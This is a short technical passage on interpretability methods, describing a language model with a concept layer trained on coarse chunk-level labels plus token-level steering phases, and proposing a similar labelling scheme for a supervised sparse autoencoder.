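Training can also use coarse labels for the most part and precise labels only where they are needed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes a language model with a built-in concept layer, which learns concepts from labels for whole chunks of text. Only the steering phases of training use labels for single tokens. These phases add a concept's direction at the labelled tokens and reward the concept layer for activating that concept, while the usual loss keeps the text coherent. Steering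 scores improved, and results on five general benchmarks hardly changed. A supervised SAE could similarly use cheap text-level labels for the encoder and a small set of token-level labels for the decoder column.
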